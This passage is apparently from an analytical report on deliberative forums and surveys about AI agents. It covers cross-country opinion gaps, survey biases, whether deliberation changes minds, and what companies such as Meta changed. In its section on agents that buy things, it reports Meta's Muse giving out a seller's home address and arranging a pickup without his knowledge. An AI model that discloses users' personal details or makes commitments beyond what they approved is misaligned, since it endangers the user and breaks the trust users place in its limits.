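Comparing ten pairs of countries on nineteen proposals gives 190 possible gaps. Even if the five publics agreed on everything, nine or ten of those gaps would pass the usual 5% test for significance. But a gap of four standard errors would arise by chance only about once in 16,000 comparisons. A five-point gap is about one standard error, and two publics with identical views would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

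The Nigerian and South African participants almost certainly came from groups with different views. Whether those groups resemble the two nations depends on how the organisers recruited the participants.

### The United States and India in 2025

The Industry-Wide Forum's published findings are mostly about what participants had in common. The preference for culturally tailored agents is the only finding that Meta specifically says held in both countries. The other findings, such as support for using agents on low-risk tasks, describe the forum as a whole, and an overall figure can hide a wide difference between countries. If the samples were equal in size, for example, 65% support overall could mean 80% in India and 50% in the United States.

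The forum on AI glasses gives separate figures for its 319 American and 261 Indian participants. The table shows their support, after deliberation, for several proposals about who should decide how people may use the glasses.

| Who should decide | Public places: US | Public places: India | Work or school: US | Work or school: India | Private: US | Private: India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 67.9% | 71.4% | 49.4% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
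| Governments | 38.9% | 74.1% | 36.0% | 70.5% | 15.2% | 47.3% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 53.3% | 34.1% | 55.5% | 15.2% | 42.4% |
| The AI assistant | 19.6% | 50.0% | 18.7% | 48.7% | 16.0% | 41.5% |
| The workplace or school | – | – | 80.4% | 79.6% | – | – |
| Nobody (no rules) | 24.3% | 37.0% | 17.4% | 36.8% | 45.4% | 47.1% |

The countries differed most over the role of governments. About twice as many Indians as Americans supported a government role in public places, at work and at school. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes a "slight preference" in India for governments to set the rules in public places, a lead of less than 3 points over individuals. Indians wanted both governments and individuals to have a say, whereas Americans clearly preferred individuals.

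Participants in both countries put the user first in private spaces, and about 80% in each country wanted the institution to decide in workplaces and schools.

The proposals about what the glasses capture are closer to delegation, since they concern how much the AI does without asking. Letting the glasses decide what to capture had 39.4% support in India and 16.0% in the United States. Americans preferred glasses that capture only what the wearer directs over glasses that ask permission by almost 40 points, while in India the difference was 5 points. If the same holds for agents, an agent that asks permission would satisfy most Indians, while many Americans would rather give the orders themselves. It may not hold, because glasses also record bystanders, and an agent booking a flight does not.

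Deliberation brought the two countries closer on AI autonomy. The gap in support for autonomous capture shrank from 34 to 23 points, mainly because Indian support fell. The gap over governments in public places did not shrink, because support rose in both countries.

### Regional patterns in Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project describes regional differences in trust. About one in three respondents in Asia generally trusted AI companies, and they had less confidence in government institutions. Europeans tended to trust public institutions and regulation more than technology companies. Respondents in Africa and the Middle East trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight. North Americans were divided between optimism about innovation and doubts about accountability.

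The project found that 31.9% of Asian respondents said they trusted AI companies. It calls this share high, but it is high only compared with other regions.

Some regional samples must also be small. The United States and Canada have about 5% of the world's people, so a proportional sample of 1,037 would include about 50 people from those two countries, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Europe would have about 95 respondents and a margin of 10 points.

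Regional averages can also hide large differences between countries. Nigeria and South Africa are both grouped under Africa but were 25 points apart on default memory. India does not fit the Asian pattern well, since its participants in the glasses forum were more willing to let governments set rules than to let companies do so.

In every region, respondents trusted family doctors most and AI chatbots second, and trusted social media platforms, elected representatives and civil servants least. Worldwide, 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. People can evidently trust a chatbot while distrusting the company behind it, so those who distrust AI companies may still be willing to use agents.

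### Agreeing with any statement

Tsoi attributes the contrast between Nigeria and South Africa to cultural differences in how people perceive AI. But differences in how people answer surveys can also raise one country's percentage. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this habit, called acquiescence, may be more common in some countries than in others.

The Indian results from the glasses forum show signs that some participants agreed with statements out of habit. On average, Indian participants supported 2.9 of the five proposals about who should decide in public places, while Americans supported 1.7. Some Indian participants also supported conflicting proposals. For workplaces and schools, 79.6% wanted the institution to decide and 36.8% wanted no rules, so at least 16% must have supported both. The American figures don't imply any such overlap. According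 to the lab's report on India, 50.9% of participants there agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% in the United States. Either the software behaved worse in India or more people there agreed with the statement out of habit.

Still, Indians did not agree with everything, and about half of them opposed glasses that decide for themselves what to capture.

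One way to allow for acquiescence is to compare each proposal with the others in the same country:

adjusted rating = average rating of the proposal − average rating of all five proposals

On the 0-to-10 scale, the five proposals for public places averaged 5.8 in India and 4.1 in the United States. Indians rated government control 7.0, which is 1.3 above their average, while Americans rated it 4.3, only 0.2 above theirs. Relative to these averages, the gap between the countries shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.1. A greater general readiness to agree among Indians could therefore account for about 60% of the gap.

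The adjustment also makes the American preference for individual choice easier to see. Participants in both countries rated that proposal at about 7, which was 3.0 above the American average but only 1.1 above the Indian average.

This method may remove too much, because an Indian participant who gives governments, companies and individuals all high ratings might sincerely want them to share the decision.

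A rougher version of this check is possible for Nigeria and South Africa. If more than 80% of South Africans supported real-time education about data use, as Tsoi's account implies, the two countries differed by at most 13 points in their support. A habit of agreeing with statements would raise Nigerian support for both education and default memory, so about half of the 24.7-point gap on memory would need another explanation. But Nigerian support for education was already close to 100%, so the habit could not have raised it much further. Researchers could test for the habit directly by giving half of the participants a reversed statement, such as "An agent should forget what I did unless I tell it to remember".

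### Recruitment and language

An online forum can only recruit people who are willing and able to spend hours on video calls, even if the organisers lend them equipment. Suppose that half of Nigerians could never have joined, and that only 40% of that half would support default memory. National support would then be about 61%, close to the South African figure. The standard error doesn't account for this difference, because it measures only the random variation from sampling people whom recruiters can reach.

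*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey about AI in eight countries, cautions that its online panels were not representative of the general population, particularly in Brazil, India and Nigeria. It adds that Indian panels are especially prone to social desirability bias, in which respondents give answers they expect others to approve of. This bias could partly explain optimism about AI in an Indian sample.

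The glasses forum allows a partial test of whether differences between the samples explain the gap between the United States and India. The Indian sample was more urban and much younger, with 62% of participants under 35 compared with 26% in the American sample. Before deliberation, urban Americans rated glasses that decide for themselves at 3.9 and rural Americans at 2.0. But Indian participants averaged 5.7, so even a wholly urban American sample would have averaged well below the Indian one. Average ratings did not differ significantly by age in either country.

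*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyses support for AI regulation in several countries, also finds differences between countries after accounting for age, gender, education, income and occupation. So demographic differences between samples probably don't fully explain the gaps between countries. Curiosity about technology is harder to rule out, since it could make people more likely both to join a forum on AI and to welcome agents.

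Gender probably has little effect on the 2024 comparison between countries. In Turkey and Saudi Arabia, men supported several proposals more than women did, but CDDRL reports that the sample was representative by gender.

Nigerians and South Africans presumably both deliberated in English in 2024. If so, translation cannot explain why they disagreed about default memory, although some participants in each country may have understood the wording less well than others. Translation could have affected the glasses forum, where Americans deliberated in English and Indians in Hindi. For example, if the Hindi phrase for "decide" sounded closer to "advise", more Indians would support letting the AI assistant decide. Comparing Indians who answer in English with those who answer in Hindi would help test this, but the two groups also tend to differ in education and income.

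### Earlier use and trust

People who already use AI may be readier to let it act, which fits the contrast between the United States and India. In the glasses forum, 57.9% of Americans did not use AI for work or school on a typical day, while 36.8% of Indians used it for between one and three hours. Recruitment may explain some of this difference, because the Indian sample was mostly urban, and in Global Dialogues 53% of urban respondents used AI daily, compared with 38% of rural ones.

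It is less clear that unfamiliarity explains South African caution. The gap between Nigerians and South Africans in the share who saw positive impacts from AI widened during deliberation, from 14.5 to 24.9 points. If unfamiliarity were the cause, learning about AI should have narrowed it. However, a few hours of discussion are a poor substitute for months of use, and part of the change could be chance. Caution may also cause unfamiliarity, since people who don't expect AI to help them are less likely to try it.

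The Collective Intelligence Project thinks that how much oversight people want often depends on whether their society tends to trust institutions or technology. This explanation is plausible, but a pattern across a few regions supports it only weakly, because regions also differ in income, age and experience of AI.

In the discussions about glasses, Americans doubted the government's motives and competence, and few wanted it to set rules. Indian participants called the government the "strongest authority" on public matters, but several also feared that it would use footage from the glasses to watch people. People may want the government to make the rules because only a government can enforce them, even if they don't trust it much.

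Global Dialogues could provide a better test, because its dataset is open and the same respondents answered questions about trust and about agents that ask permission. An analyst could check whether people who trust AI companies are more willing than others in their country to let an agent act without asking. Comparing people within a country would remove differences in national recruitment and much of the difference in language, though individuals also vary in how readily they agree with statements.

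## Whether these results should guide developers

In September 2026, Meta, which had taken part in both Stanford forums, released an agent that shops, books and pays for its users. Its designers had to decide questions that participants had discussed, such as whether the agent asks before it pays. The organisers believe the public's answers should guide such decisions. Sceptics doubt that the answers are sound enough to do so, or that companies will follow them when they are inconvenient.

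### The organisers' case

Somebody has to choose how an agent behaves, and at present a few employees at AI companies do. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that companies set these rules behind closed doors, and that competition, haste and blind spots lead even well-intentioned companies to get them wrong. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, similarly warns that without an alternative "private defaults become global rules".

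The organisers argue that people give better advice once they have heard the arguments, so deliberation can teach a company things that an ordinary poll or click data would not, though those methods cost less. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab contrasts "considered feedback" with a "knee-jerk reaction". Suppose a designer asks a man whether an agent should remember everything he tells it. He may say yes because it sounds convenient. After an hour of discussion with people who have been through a divorce or a serious illness, he may still say yes, but he will have thought about the personal information he would be giving the agent.

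*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) extends this argument. People who disagree about which opinion is right can still agree on a fair way of forming one. The paper argues that deliberative polls are a fair way to do this because participants hear opposing views, learn something, and change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. By this reasoning, a company that followed the results could defend its choice even to users who would have chosen differently.

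The organisers also say that companies can act on what they hear. The Stanford lab expected the Industry-Wide Forum to improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want from agents, and to help the industry develop common standards. Meta's most concrete example is its 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, its online virtual worlds. It credits the forum with a "direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public worlds. The Collective Intelligence Project is building a test of whether agents behave as people prefer, such as in how they balance asking permission with acting quickly.

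### The sceptics' case

Companies help choose the questions. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, and develops the briefing materials with the Stanford lab and outside experts. One guiding question in 2024 was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users", which assumes that they should. Meta then concluded that the public in the five countries "supports a vision for personalized AI". Participants could reject any proposal and did compare tailored agents with standardised ones, so the question did not determine their answers, but it was a poor way to find out whether people would prefer an agent that does much less.

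Brian Charlebois, a reader, raised a related objection in a comment on the Collective Intelligence Project's review. He wrote that the Project's control over topics, participants and sessions damages trust and excludes people who would never join a structured dialogue. He was promoting a rival project, an open database of opinions, but some people do avoid structured dialogues, and they may well feel differently about agents from those who take part.

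The organisers also have ties to the industry they advise. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Google.org among its funders and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Research among its partners. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* announces an invitation-only symposium for July 2026, where industry leaders and experts would discuss the "obstacles people face in adopting AI". People who want agents to ask first might not see that preference as an obstacle. These ties give outsiders a reason to want the full figures, though they don't make the results wrong.

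Companies are also free to ignore the answers. Siu concedes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to consult the public. Government consultations have a similar problem. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on public comments about AI policy in the United States, Australia and Colombia, where fewer than 1% of citizens took part and policymakers rarely showed how the comments had affected their decisions. A deliberative poll avoids low turnout by recruiting a sample, but participants still depend on the company to say what it did with their answers.

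Safeguards are easy to support when respondents don't have to give anything up for them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a participant can give a 10 to final approval, regular reminders and automatic refunds, although an agent with all three would be slower and probably more expensive. The sixth round of Global Dialogues did mention slower performance, so its respondents accepted at least some trade-off.

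Participants don't approve every safeguard, though. In 2023, support fell during deliberation for a chatbot that reminds users in every response that it is a bot, probably because people could imagine how annoying that would be. The objection is stronger for drawbacks that are harder to see, such as the effect of refunds on prices.

### Whether deliberation changed minds

If participants' opinions did not change during a forum, an ordinary poll would have done as well. The 2024 forum could test whether deliberation changed opinions because it had a control group that resembled the participants in demography and attitudes to AI. But CDDRL's brief reports which claims gained and lost approval among participants without comparing these changes with the control group's, so readers cannot tell how much of the change the forum caused.

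AI use among Turkish participants rose from nearly 70% to 84%, so nearly half of those who had not used it before said they had by the second survey. This change in behaviour may be better evidence than a change in a rating. However, CDDRL gives no matching figure for Turkish controls, some of whom probably also tried AI in the meantime. Some participants may also have learned from the briefing that a tool they already used counts as AI. And someone curious enough to try a chatbot could hold any view on whether an agent should ask before it pays.

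Stronger evidence comes from Stanford's earlier forums. *Beyond Polarization* compares participants with controls in the 2022 forum on the metaverse and the 2023 forum on chatbots. It looks beyond averages, because these can hide changes of mind. If Ana's rating of a proposal rises from 3 to 8 while Ben's falls from 8 to 3, the average stays the same, but the two have swapped places. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, captures such swaps across all possible pairs of people:

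τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

τ equals 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if half of the pairs swap. The table gives τ for the median question and the share of swapped pairs it implies.

| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
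| Pairs that swapped | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 7.3%, 3.3% | 9.4%, 7.6% | 9.2%, 5.9% | 8.3%, 8.2% |
| Questions on which disagreement grew | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Pairs of participants swapped order more often than pairs of controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, which is far too consistent to be chance. But the difference is small, about 3 extra swaps in every 100 pairs. Nearly a third of the pairs in the 2023 control group swapped even though nobody had given them any arguments. Many people evidently give a 6 one week and a 7 the next, which supports the organisers' claim that first answers on an unfamiliar subject are unsteady. Most of the reshuffling among participants would therefore probably have happened without a forum.

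Deliberation also helped people form opinions. In 2023, "no opinion" answers fell by 3.3 points among participants and by 0.1 among controls. People with extreme views moved towards the middle slightly more than controls did. But in 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 questions, so a company cannot count on a forum to produce a consensus it can follow.

The controls received no briefing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reading from that of talking. A third event in the same analysis provides some evidence about talking. In 2021, 617 people discussed political and climate reforms in 116 groups. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups whose members spoke in favour of it, even among those who stayed silent on the subject. The link was stronger where speakers justified their views. But an AI model scored the justifications on their use of examples and anecdotes,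 and a vivid anecdote can mislead people as easily as inform them, so the stronger link may not mean that good reasons persuaded people. The event also had no control group, and speakers may have been voicing opinions they had already formed from the briefing.

Hewitt and colleagues provide a check from outside the forums. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum, and the rest talked about travel. The conversations about the proposals, which lasted ten minutes on average, tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while those about travel did not. The shifts in the forums therefore don't seem to come entirely from one set of briefing materials or from pressure within small groups.

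A ten-minute chat has some of the same effects as a forum, but a company may still have reason to pay for the forum. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not narrow after the chats. Hearing from people on the other side may be hard for a chatbot to replace.

These studies, which cover chatbots, the metaverse and American politics, show that deliberation changes some opinions, usually by a modest amount. Nobody has published the same analysis of the forums on agents, where participants had less experience to draw on and may have had more to learn.

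### What people did once agents could buy things

Most respondents in the sixth round of Global Dialogues could only predict how they would feel about agents that handle money, and a year later companies were offering such agents.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent that books, buys and negotiates. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that people had downloaded Muse about 3.4 million times by the end of the month (Le Recul, *Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI introduced its own personal agents, called Dots, in late September (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026) and gave them a way to pay in November.

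These launches seem to conflict with what people say. Just after Muse's release, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. If millions then installed an agent that does so, perhaps surveys about caution are worth little.

The download numbers don't support that conclusion. Even if every download in September belonged to a different American, only about 1% of the country had installed Muse. If Americans are like the respondents in Global Dialogues, eight in ten want agents to ask first. The other two in ten would number nearly 70 million, so Muse could have grown tenfold without attracting anyone who wants to be asked. Early users are also unlikely to resemble the representative samples that the forums tried to recruit, and the 2024 forum's five countries didn't include the United States.

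A download also shows little about what somebody lets the agent do. One person may use Muse to compare prices and buy the item herself. Another may want to use it for all his shopping but be unable to, because Amazon has barred Muse from its store. The figures for Dots would be even harder to interpret, because OpenAI at first limited purchases to Americans on its Pro plan.

Most importantly, both products require the user's approval for every purchase. Muse can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app, but it needs separate approval for each purchase, even if she has connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase made with ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves the payment, for instance with a fingerprint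 (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

Someone who adopts either agent therefore keeps the final approval that made participants in the Industry-Wide Forum more open to risky tasks. The forum's results suggest that people would adopt such agents, but adoption does not prove that the approvals were the reason, because no version without them was available.

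Requiring approval for purchases does not cover every commitment an agent can make for a user. In late September, a man in Toronto was using Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that the agent negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup. He didn't know anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that he had given Muse standing permission to reply to messages and expected it to ask again before a visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

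Meta said it was investigating, and the agent may have stayed within its permissions. The case still supports the participants' broader wording, which was about approval before "finalizing an action", whether or not the action involves a payment, because a disclosed home address is harder to take back than the price of a keyboard.

The approvals may also be temporary. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. That change could test how much users want control, which downloads cannot do. For example, a company could let experienced users turn off approval for spending below a limit they choose. If most set the limit at $20 and hardly anyone set it at $500, their behaviour would match the forum's distinction between low-risk and high-risk tasks. If most turned off approval for any amount, the wish for control would look much weaker than the surveys suggest. Researchers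 would still need to know whether those users had decided to give up control or were just tired of prompts, as many programmers seem to be.

### What companies say they changed

Meta has published the most about its response. Its pages attribute these changes to the forums:

| Forum | Changes that Meta names |
|---|---|
| 2022, the metaverse | Mute assist for creators of public worlds |
| 2023, chatbots | User notifications, an approach to memory, a more neutral default for agents |
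| 2024, agents | None |
| 2025, Industry-Wide Forum | None |

In April 2024, Meta said only that its teams were reviewing the 2023 results. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the forum informed the company's strategy on what chatbots may remember, guided features such as user notifications, and helped a team of designers decide that agents should start with "a more neutral user experience".

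Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. The forum's figures confirm this, but slightly more participants supported a version that also let users see and delete their history. Meta omits this from its sentence on memory, although it mentions user controls elsewhere. The finding also suited Meta, because a chatbot that remembers more is a more useful product.

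The neutral default is better evidence that the forum made a difference, since a warmer agent might have kept people talking longer. It also fits the results, because human-like chatbots lacked majority support in most countries. But Meta doesn't explain what "neutral" means, which product has this default or what the team would otherwise have chosen. Mute assist is easier to check because it is a named feature.

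In 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta promised to publish more about how it acted on results, and the lab promised to hold calls with past participants to explain Meta's response. Seventeen months after the 2024 forum, Meta listed the findings on its page about the event and looked forward to "personal superintelligence", but named no product or policy that had changed. Its page on the 2025 forum also lists only findings, which is less surprising four months after the event. In the June 2026 version of its overview, Meta still promised updates. In the passage on responsible AI in its *Human rights report* for 2025, Meta says that the forums and other consultations informed its work, but gives no example of how.

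Meta may have done more than it reports. It says a forum can influence many decisions over several years, and companies rarely discuss unreleased products. Still, outsiders cannot credit Meta for changes that are not public.

The other companies have reported less. After the Industry-Wide Forum, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said in the Stanford lab's announcement that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which she listed as security, privacy and safeguards. She saw the results as support for what Cohere was already doing. PayPal's statement predates the forum, as do those from DoorDash and Microsoft in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. All three welcome the forum, but none commits the company to a change.

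Muse's approval step matches what the forum's participants wanted, but Meta would probably have added it without consulting anyone. Any company that lets software spend customers' money has reason to fear fraud and disputed charges. OpenAI, which was not among the six companies and built its payment system with Visa, Mastercard and American Express, requires approval too. Better evidence of the forum's influence would be a change that goes against a company's commercial interests and that its competitors have not made.

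The Collective Intelligence Project makes larger claims. It reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used insights from Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025. The review names none of the models or decisions, so these claims are as hard to check as Meta's.

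### One question, three percentages

A company that wants to follow public opinion also has to interpret it correctly, and headline figures can mislead. The Collective Intelligence Project has published three different figures (58%, 38% and 36.6%) for the share of people who agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. With about a thousand respondents, chance might explain the difference between 36.6% and 38%, but it could not plausibly explain the difference between either figure and 58%.

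*Democracy and AI* seems to have attached the 58% to a question about decisions when it came from a question about trust. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of respondents in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so. 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives.

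| Where the figure appears | What 58% describes | Share who think AI could decide better |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Social Cohesion, on round four | Trust in their chatbot | 38% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, on round six | – | 38% |
| Its 2025 index | Trust in chatbots over elected representatives | 37% |
| *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025 | Belief that AI could decide better | 58% |
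| Its post on round nine | – | 36.6% |

The project's research director, Agnew, also gives 37% for better decisions and 56.6% for trust in chatbots, which makes it more likely that the review contains a mistake. The review also reports more than 10,000 participants in six rounds, although a typical round has about a thousand.

The 2025 index gives a third version, that 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives. That doesn't follow from 58% trusting chatbots and 28% trusting officials, because the same person can trust both. From those two figures alone, the share who trust their chatbot but not their officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

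The remaining figures, from 36.6% to 38%, are too close together to show a trend. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says that agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025. But with a thousand people in each round, a difference of less than about 4 points could plausibly be due to chance, and agreement was back at 36.6% in the ninth round.

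A company developing an agent to deal with public services could misread even the correct figure as meaning that more than a third of people would let AI decide for them. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.
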